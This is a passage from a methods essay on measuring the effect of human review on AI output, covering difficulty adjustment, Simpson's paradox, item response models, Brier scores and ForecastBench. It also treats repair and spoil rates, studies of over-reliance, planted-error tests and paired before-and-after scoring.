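Grades on a fixed scale have some of the same problems. The edited summaries in the experiment described earlier rose from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 7, a gain of 0.8 points, or 35% of the distance to the top of the scale. A summary that started at 6.5 could have gained at most 0.5 points.

### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that real differences hardly show. Suppose one reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's wrong answers, another corrects 90%, and neither makes a right answer wrong. On an easy task where the AI alone scores 95%, the reviewers raise the score to 98% and 99.5%, a difference of 1.5 points. On a hard task where the AI alone scores 30%, they raise it to 72% and 93%, a difference of 21 points.

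When the AI's pass rate is low, a floor effect can hide the damage a reviewer does. A reviewer who spoils one in ten right answers lowers the pass rate by 9.5 points on the easy task but only 3 on the hard one, because the AI gave few right answers to spoil. A task so hard that neither the AI nor the reviewer ever succeeds provides no information about either of them.

Small gains near the ceiling also require large samples to detect. An evaluator comparing separate groups of outputs needs about 1,500 per group on the easy task and about 350 on the hard one to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

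Score ceilings make it hard to tell who benefits most from working with AI, because people who do well alone have less room to improve. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The participants answered some questions alone and others with one of two AI models, which raised accuracy by an average of 16 or 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The improvement was largest on the hardest questions and for the people who did worst alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the ceiling explains part of this pattern. They also measured how much AI improves people's accuracy, so their averages don't show how much human review improves AI output.

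Evaluators also have to decide which tasks are hard without using the results they are about to compare. If they label every task the AI got wrong as hard, the AI scores 0% on hard tasks and 100% on easy ones. Review can then only raise the score on hard tasks and lower it on easy ones, even if the reviewer is guessing. Sorting tasks by a few AI attempts creates a milder form of this bias, because some tasks will look hard only through bad luck. It is safer to sort them by earlier attempts or other systems' results. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasting systems, sorts questions by how evenly the systems' average forecast spreads probability over the possible answers, without using the actual outcome.

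### Simpson's paradox

Now suppose an organisation sends most of its hard tasks to reviewers and releases most of the easy ones unreviewed. The success rates on each kind of task are the same as before.

| | AI alone | Reviewed output |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 760 of 800 right (95%) | 388 of 400 right (97%) |
| Hard tasks | 60 of 200 right (30%) | 240 of 600 right (40%) |
| All tasks | 820 of 1,000 right (82%) | 628 of 1,000 right (62.8%) |

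Reviewed output is better on both easy and hard tasks, but 19 points worse overall. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because hard tasks make up 60% of the reviewed output but only 20% of the unreviewed output. A manager who saw only the bottom row might dismiss the reviewers even though they were improving output on both kinds of task.

If a company gradually stops reviewing easy tasks as its AI improves, the success rate of its reviewed output can fall even if the reviewers are getting better.

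The usual remedy is standardisation, which applies both sets of success rates to the same mix of tasks. Of the 2,000 tasks in the table, 60% are easy. With that mix, AI alone would get 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69% right, and reviewed output would get 0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 40 = 74.2%. The standardised gain is 5.2 percentage points.

The overall gain in percentage points is the average of the gains on each kind of task, weighted by how common each kind is, so it is easy to recalculate for a different mix of tasks. If review adds 2 points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones, an organisation whose tasks were 90% hard could expect a gain of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 points. Colnet and colleagues point out that such projections assume the effect within each group is the same in the new setting as in the old one. That assumption fails if "hard" covers a wide range of difficulty and reviewers in the new setting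 receive the hardest of those tasks.

The mix of easy and hard tasks can determine whether review helps overall. If review lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points on easy tasks and raises it by 10 on hard ones, it helps overall only when more than 23% of the tasks are hard. Two organisations with identical reviewers and AI could therefore correctly make opposite decisions about reviewing everything, because their mix of tasks differs.

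### Item response models

Dividing tasks into easy and hard is crude when every task differs. Item response models, which psychologists use to analyse exams, estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each performer together. In one of the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability pᵢⱼ that performer i succeeds on task j follows

ln[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = θᵢ − δⱼ,

where θᵢ is the performer's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A performer whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

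An evaluator can treat the AI alone as one performer and the AI with each reviewer as another. The benefit of review is the difference between the AI's ability with a reviewer and its ability alone, in log-odds. If the AI's ability alone is set to 0, the easy task in the running example has a difficulty of −2.94 and the hard one 0.85. If review raises ability by 0.5, the predicted success rates are 96.9% and 41.4%, close to the actual 97% and 40%. In this model, review has nearly the same effect on both tasks, and the gains of 2 and 10 points differ mostly because the success rate on the easy task starts near 100%.

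The model can also be used to compare reviewers who handled different tasks. Suppose reviewer A gets 80% right on tasks where AI alone gets 90%, and reviewer B gets 60% right on tasks where AI alone gets 40%. Reviewer A has the higher score, but in log-odds A is 0.81 below AI alone and B is 0.81 above it.

Software fits the model by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely. If two reviewers share no tasks, and no other performer has attempted both sets, there is no way to tell a weak reviewer from a hard set of tasks. Here the AI has attempted both sets, which links the reviewers' results.

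The Rasch model assumes that all performers find the same tasks hard, which is doubtful when they include both people and machines. Riedl and Weidmann relax this assumption by giving each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question a separate difficulty in each condition. Their model predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability per person. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Choosing reviewers by how well they do the task unaided may therefore work badly, although the people in this dataset chatted with an AI and did not check its finished work.

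Treating tasks as a sample can also change a conclusion, because even thousands of answers to the same few questions can leave a lot of uncertainty about performance on other questions. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice, a set-up closer to review. On the questions used, people with advice did better than both people alone and AI alone. When they modelled those questions as a random sample from a larger pool, the result held for two tasks that involved classifying a text's sentiment, but not for logic questions from a law school admission test.

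### The Brier score

Some AI systems produce probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a shipment will be late. The usual measure of their error is the Brier score,

b = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

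If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a score proper. No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. Someone who correctly gives coin tosses a 50% chance therefore gets a worse score (0.25) than someone who gives those 1% events a 10% chance (about 0.018).

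Raw Brier scores therefore depend heavily on the questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by picking easy ones. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to differences between questions and 0.5% to differences between models. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but a small change in the questions could still outweigh a real difference between forecasters.

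A simple correction is to compare each forecast with other forecasts on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast at the time. The 2020 paper subtracts the average score on the question and divides by the standard deviation. *An IRT forecasting model* goes further and adapts item response models to probability forecasts, which puts forecasters' expertise and events' difficulty on one scale.

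### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench is a continuing test in which AI systems forecast real events. Its organisers compare them with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that they dropped plain Brier scores because forecasters had answered different sets of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the method that ForecastBench adopted in March 2026:

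1. Calculate the Brier score bᵢ on each question.
2. Subtract the question's difficulty γᵢ. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, γᵢ is the Brier score of the market price. For questions generated from datasets, such as share prices, a statistical model estimates γᵢ from how well all the forecasters did, allowing for how good each of them is.
3. Add the average difficulty γ̄, which returns the score to a familiar scale. The adjusted score is bᵢ − γᵢ + γ̄.
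4. Average the adjusted scores and convert the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50.

Suppose γ̄ is 0.08. The market's probability for an event is 60%, a forecaster's is 50%, and the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and the market's is 0.36, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.03. On another question, the market's probability is 95%, the forecaster's is 90%, and the event happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.0025, so the adjusted score is 0.0875. If AI-only and reviewed output are scored on the same questions, γᵢ cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the adjustment doesn't change the average gain in Brier score.

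There is decent evidence that the adjustment helps when the questions differ. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, reports that in the organisers' simulations, forecasters' adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with their true skill, against 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But Dominus also found that the adjustment overcorrects on market questions. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.3, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.2, so subtracting the full 0.3 makes forecasters look better on questions where the market scored badly. The effect on the superforecasters' score was negligible because their mix of questions happened to balance out.

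Dominus also shows why the published index isn't comparable across dates. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. Their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although the forecasts hadn't changed, because newer questions were harder and γ̄ rose by 37%. An organisation that tracked its reviewers with such an index could wrongly conclude that their reviewing had got worse when their tasks had got harder.

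Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that switching from Brier scores to the index moved the projected date at which AI would match superforecasters from March to May 2027, because a straight trend in Brier scores becomes a curve when you take the square root. They also described the index as proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, accepted a reader's correction that it is not. For a single forecast, the index is based on absolute error, so someone who believes an event has a 60% chance gets the best expected index by answering 100%. An organisation that pays reviewers for accurate probabilities should use the Brier score instead.

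The projection was soon out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already objected in April that such comparisons are extrapolated, because the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the objection is sound. Bastani and colleagues had noted that one leading model shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through other models' results. The institute itself says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

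*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a direct comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935).

### What users experience

One objection to all these adjustments is that adjusted scores don't measure the results users get. In the Simpson's paradox example, people who relied on reviewed output got a right answer 62.8% of the time. The standardised figure of 74.2% is for a mix of tasks they didn't have. A hospital with unusually ill patients may have excellent reviewers and still send out many wrong answers, and an adjusted score could make that look acceptable.

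This is a good reason to keep publishing the raw figures, but the raw average doesn't describe what most users experience either. Users got a right answer on 97% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting the number of tasks and the success rate before and after review for each difficulty band, along with the raw and standardised totals. *Evolving with Open Worlds* similarly reports both the absolute error of forecasts and an error adjusted for the question within easy, medium and hard bands. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* also recommends that benchmarks break scores down by question.

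Dividing tasks into difficulty bands leaves fewer tasks in each band. With 40 tasks in a band and a success rate of 40%, the 95% confidence interval is about 15 percentage points either way, too wide to detect most effects of review. With enough bands, one will probably show a large gain or loss by chance. A modest evaluation can usually support no more than three or four bands, fixed before anyone sees the results.

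## Errors corrected and correct answers spoiled

Comparing success rates before and after review shows only the net effect. To measure corrections and new errors separately, an evaluator needs the repair rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that review corrects) and the spoil rate (the share of correct AI outputs that review makes wrong).

### The break-even error rate

As before, let a be the success rate of AI alone and r the success rate after review. Let f be the repair rate and s the spoil rate. The right answers after review consist of the AI's right answers that the reviewer did not spoil, a(1 − s), and its wrong answers that the reviewer repaired, (1 − a)f. The gain is therefore

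r − a = (1 − a)f − as,

or the AI's error rate times the repair rate, minus its success rate times the spoil rate. Suppose reviewers repair 50% of wrong answers and spoil 5% of right ones.

| AI's error rate | Repaired per 100 outputs | Spoiled per 100 outputs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | +22.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 9.1% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 |
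| 1% | 0.5 | 4.95 | −4.45 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, they have fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil, so their work turns from a gain into a loss. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even error rate,

s / (f + s),

which is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, for these reviewers.

Reviewers with the same gain today can have very different prospects:

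| Repair rate | Spoil rate | Gain when AI errs 20% of the time | Gain when AI errs 5% of the time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | +6 | +1.5 | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | +6 | −2.25 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 15% | +6 | −9.75 | 14.3% |

An organisation that recorded only the 6-point gain couldn't predict what would happen after it bought a better AI system. With that system, the reviewers who correct the most errors in this table would also do the most harm.

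The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the spoil rate. A reviewer who ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI was, repairs 80% of the AI's errors and spoils 20% of its right answers. The break-even rate is then 20%, the same as the reviewer's own error rate. If the reviewer accepts the AI's answer half the time at random, the repair and spoil rates both halve and the break-even rate stays at 20%. Accepting more of the AI's answers doesn't lower the break-even rate unless the reviewer has at least some ability to tell which ones are right. A reviewer can improve on an AI that errs 5% of the time only if the repair rate is more than 19 times the spoil rate.

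All this assumes errors are equally bad. If an AI error that slips through is ten times as bad as an error a reviewer introduces, the break-even rate for the reviewers in the first table falls from 9.1% to 1.0%.

The repair and spoil rates can also change with the AI. A better system may make subtler mistakes, which are harder to repair. People who seldom find a mistake may stop looking, which lowers both rates. Researchers call accepting wrong AI output over-reliance and rejecting correct output under-reliance. Under-reliance can cancel out the benefit of a good system. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

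### Physicians with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to each classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system that got worse during the trial. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks.

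Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block and more accurate than it in the other three. The formula predicts this reversal, though here the AI was getting worse instead of better.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct classification was a repair, and the repair rate was 58%. In the first block, accuracy was 81%, so the spoil rate must have been between 9% (if participants repaired none of the AI's errors) and 21% (if they repaired all of them). If they repaired 58% in that block too, they spoiled about 16% of the AI's correct recommendations, and their break-even error rate was a little over 20%.

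A repair rate of 58% is poor, since people who ignored the AI and guessed between the two answers would reach 50%. Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so the 58% may not apply to ordinary errors. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, and 18 of the 48 people counted as physicians were final-year medical students.

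Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, a technique that is supposed to reduce over-reliance. In the last block they got 52% right, against 65% for the other participants. Their accuracy before seeing the recommendation had not declined significantly over the experiment, so they must have been abandoning right answers for the AI's wrong ones. But HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 which suggests that committing to a hypothesis first may reduce over-reliance. Whether the technique works probably depends on the task and on how confident people are in their first answer.

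### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Organisations can give reviewers an AI assistant in the hope of catching more errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of assistance on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about whether a household robot should carry out a task, and others were about whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. The experiment tested the help given to reviewers, not the value of review itself. People answered with or without help, and the researchers compared their answers with those AI models gave on their own.

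One assistant, built on Claude Sonnet, showed the person up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other, built on Gemini, split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the final one.

People were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. The changes were much larger within the questions the models got wrong and within those they got right. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with the subtasks. On questions the models got right, it rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points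 with the subtasks.

Suppose an organisation had replaced the model's answers with the people's. The published figures then imply these repair and spoil rates:

| | Repair rate | Spoil rate | People minus model, in points | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 37% | 24% | −2.8 | 39% |
| Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | 21% | 16% | −3.6 | 44% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36% | 22% | −1 | 38% |
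| Subtasks, compared with Gemini | 22% | 11% | +1 | 33% |

Both kinds of help lowered both the repair rate and the spoil rate. The candidate answers reduced repairs proportionally more than spoils, so people fell further behind Sonnet. The subtasks halved the spoil rate, so people finished slightly ahead of Gemini even though they corrected far fewer of its errors. A lower repair rate is therefore not always bad for accuracy. But it is a serious problem when reviewers are meant to be an independent check, because nobody will notice an error that the reviewer and the model share.

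The effects also varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. The candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of factual questions, and by 6.2 points on the deception questions. The assistants had no web search, which may explain part of the fall on FACTS. On detailed, unsafe plans that a robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

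Showing people alternatives did little to make them question the model's top-ranked answer. When that answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer chose the right one on the deception questions, and only 16% did on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. On questions about cultural knowledge, the subtasks left people little to do because the assistant had already filled in 96% of the answers.

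Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They collected the conditions in separate studies and have no records showing that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. They also report that unequal panel sizes at first reversed their apparent result. On FACTS they had about seven responses per question without help, including some from before their rating platform existed, but only about three with help. A larger panel votes more accurately. If each person is right 70% of the time on a two-way question and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. The smaller panels made help look harmful until the researchers removed the older responses.

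In the comparison without help, people were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. An organisation that chose between people and Gemini by overall accuracy would have chosen Gemini, and fewer of Sonnet's errors would have been corrected on those seven datasets.

The errors people corrected also differed in kind from the correct answers they spoiled. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe task that people accepted. If an unsafe action is worse than a needless refusal, these reviewers are more useful than their net accuracy suggests.

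### How often people are right when the AI is wrong

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found less to gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and deception detection. They excluded one source because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% of it right. On the test questions from the other eight, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers according to how confident each side was gave 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone.

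The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, which is fewer than three in ten of the AI's errors. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could therefore have answered only about 78% of questions correctly.

Xu and colleagues also gave people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 191 questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point increase could be due to chance. Unlike the candidate answers in the newer study, this help did not appear to make people correct fewer of the AI's errors, but the results come from only 122 test questions.

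Human review has produced larger gains in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people's majority verdict replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people could also see evidence the AI had found. Review with that evidence reduced the AI's errors by 29%, compared with about 1% in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

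Repair and spoil rates probably explain the difference. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The fact-checkers could research each claim online, whereas many of Xu and colleagues' questions needed expertise that ordinary participants lack. Part of the difference may also be an artefact. Jain and colleagues used a confidence cut-off that gave some of the highest accuracy on the same sentences, which inflates the result, while Xu and colleagues set theirs on separate questions. But there was still a gain when Jain and colleagues applied the same cut-off to new ratings, with accuracy at 90.3% without any help.

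Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help to see which made people rely on the AI too much. Without help, individual raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Search results and quoted evidence raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second increase could be due to chance. The evidence therefore cut the spoil rate from 29% to 21% without reducing the repair rate. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on up to 86% of the sentences that the AI got right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it got wrong.

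As raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence, which had helped earlier, no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An organisation that measures its reviewers' repair and spoil rates only once, soon after hiring them, may therefore be basing decisions on outdated figures.

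### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In most of these experiments, people answered a question themselves, with or without hints. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested something closer to ordinary review. They paid 106 freelancers to check a GPT-4 model's written answers to 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online.

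The model was right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also got a list of research questions written by the model. Many hours of review didn't improve accuracy, but the freelancers may still have repaired some errors. With an AI error rate of 25%, a repair rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 11% would produce the same 74%. The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

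In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an older model about four such problems each. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who first read arguments written by the model for both possible answers did better than the others on problems the model got wrong, but not overall.

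In earlier, more hopeful work, people who consulted a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy corrects errors only where the reviewer knows an answer that the model gets wrong, so it will work less often as models improve. This may also partly explain why people in Merali's experiment lowered the grades of the strongest models' work. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried. Their freelancers also mostly checked answers outside their own field, and a lawyer reviewing contract law might do much better.

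### Planting errors to measure the repair rate

Measuring repair rates from natural errors takes a lot of checking when the AI makes few errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, an evaluator has to determine whether each of 2,000 outputs is correct to find 40 errors. In a planted-error test, the evaluator instead puts known errors into some outputs, gives those outputs to reviewers and counts how many of the errors they correct. The technology commentator Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to any executive who claims that human oversight keeps an AI system safe.

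Researchers have long used a similar method, giving reviewers advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier work in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect system advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The repair rate was therefore at most 52% to 67%, since a physician who overrules wrong advice can still reach another wrong answer.

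Planted errors also let researchers change one thing at a time. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw work that deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers randomly labelled the grade as coming from a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher to grade the exercise.

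When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 was labeled as a colleague's, and by 1.59 points if it was labeled as an AI's. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap with the AI label, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore seem to defer to an AI more than to a colleague when the suggested grade is too low, but not when it is too high.

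The error that remained in both groups matters more than the label. The planted grade was 3 points too low, and the teachers' own grades were still off by about half that. The mistake was also unusually easy to find, because the teachers had seen a list that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. But they graded one imaginary exercise for a €0.50 donation to charity, and might take more care over a real student's grade.

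Goulas and colleagues' design can't show whether the AI label helps or harms accuracy overall, because every grade they planted was wrong. The same deference that kept a wrong grade in place would also keep a right one. To measure the spoil rate, a test must include outputs known to be right. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to evaluate eight AI-written passages, four sound and four with deliberate errors of evidence or reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* instead describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who saw erroneous AI recommendations with others who saw error-free ones.

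Half of the passages contained errors, so readers had good reason to expect one in any passage. A reviewer at work might see one error in 50 outputs and pay less attention. A high rate of planted errors can therefore overstate the repair rate. It may also overstate the spoil rate, because people who expect errors may see errors that aren't there.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. An evaluator who changes a date or reverses a conclusion leaves a contradiction with the rest of the text, while an AI's own mistake is often consistent with the text around it. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and spoil 5% of correct outputs. The break-even error rate calculated from planted errors would be 5.9%, but the true rate would be 11.1%. If the AI errs 8% of the time, the organisation will expect review to raise accuracy by 1.8 percentage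 points, but review will lower it by 1.4.

The same assumption affects attempts to count the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 planted errors and 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally likely to be caught, there were an estimated 12/0.6, or 20, natural errors, and reviewers missed 8. But if reviewers are only half as likely to catch natural errors as planted ones, there were an estimated 40, and they missed 28.

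Planting real mistakes that the AI made in the past should make the test more realistic, though these are still easier to catch than average in one respect, since somebody already noticed them. The evaluator can also plant errors rarely, without telling reviewers which outputs are part of the test. The evaluator must then remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the outputs reach users.

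Because errors are planted rarely, the test takes a long time, and a short test gives imprecise results. With 40 planted errors and a repair rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the repair rate runs from about 35% to 65%. With 400 outputs known to be right and a spoil rate of 5%, the interval for the spoil rate runs from about 3% to 7%. If we combine the extremes of both intervals, the break-even error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 17%. If the AI's error rate falls inside that range, the test can't show whether review helps, and the evaluator will need more data or a direct comparison of the outputs before and after review.

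## Scoring the same output before and after review

To measure how review changes an AI system's ordinary output, rather than how reviewers handle planted errors, an evaluator can score each output before and after review. Because this paired design compares each output with itself, it usually needs far fewer outputs than comparing reviewed outputs with different, unreviewed ones.

### Collecting the pairs

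1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that reviewers would normally get, and save each draft before anyone opens it.
2. Let the reviewers work as usual, then save the final version, the reviewer's name and the minutes spent.
3. Remove anything that shows which version is which, such as tracked changes, initials and timestamps.
4. Shuffle all the versions and give them to graders who took no part in the review.
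5. Have the graders score every version against the same written criteria, then subtract each draft's score from the score of its reviewed version.

If an evaluator skips the grading and uses the reviewed version as the answer key, the reviewed output scores 100% by definition, and every change counts as a correction, even a harmful one.

Counting edits cannot replace scoring the output before and after review. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares research abstracts before and after people edited them. Editing sessions averaged about 300 edits, yet in paired tests the AI-written abstracts changed significantly in only two ways. They became more economical and scored lower on a measure of agency. The paper concludes that human revision did not improve their final quality.

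### Why task difficulty cancels out

The statistics of paired data are old. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out for tests of language models, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The same reasoning applies to review. Write the scores of the draft and the reviewed version of output i as

aᵢ = tᵢ + uᵢ and rᵢ = tᵢ + g + vᵢ,

where tᵢ is how easy the task is, g is the average gain from review, and uᵢ and vᵢ are everything else that affects the scores. Subtracting gives

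rᵢ − aᵢ = g + vᵢ − uᵢ,

so the easiness of the task drops out. In terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation,

Var(r − a) = Var(r) + Var(a) − 2 Cov(r, a).

The covariance, Cov(r, a), is positive if both versions tend to score well on the same tasks. Two unrelated samples have a covariance of zero, so nothing is subtracted from the first two terms. If the two variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ.

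Miller's example uses two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference between their scores. Miller gives the reduction as only a third, an arithmetic error that carries over into the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. With the correct variance, Miller's formula gives about 730. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 real comparisons between models.

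Pairing should often help more when measuring review than when comparing two models, because the reviewed version starts as a copy of the draft and so shares the random variation in the draft's quality. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. In paired comparisons between models, the second kind was usually larger. On a test of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference, by 8 for a paired one, and by only 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages many answers to each question.

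An evaluator who reran the AI to get its unaided score would reintroduce this answer noise. The new draft might be right where the draft the reviewer received was wrong, and the reviewer would not have caused that difference. Saving the original draft and scoring that avoids the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right. Review fixes 60 of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 30 of the right ones.

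| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong before review | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The success rate rises from 80% to 83%. If we treat the two rates as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the 3-point gain is

√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1,000) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.7, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so review might have done nothing.

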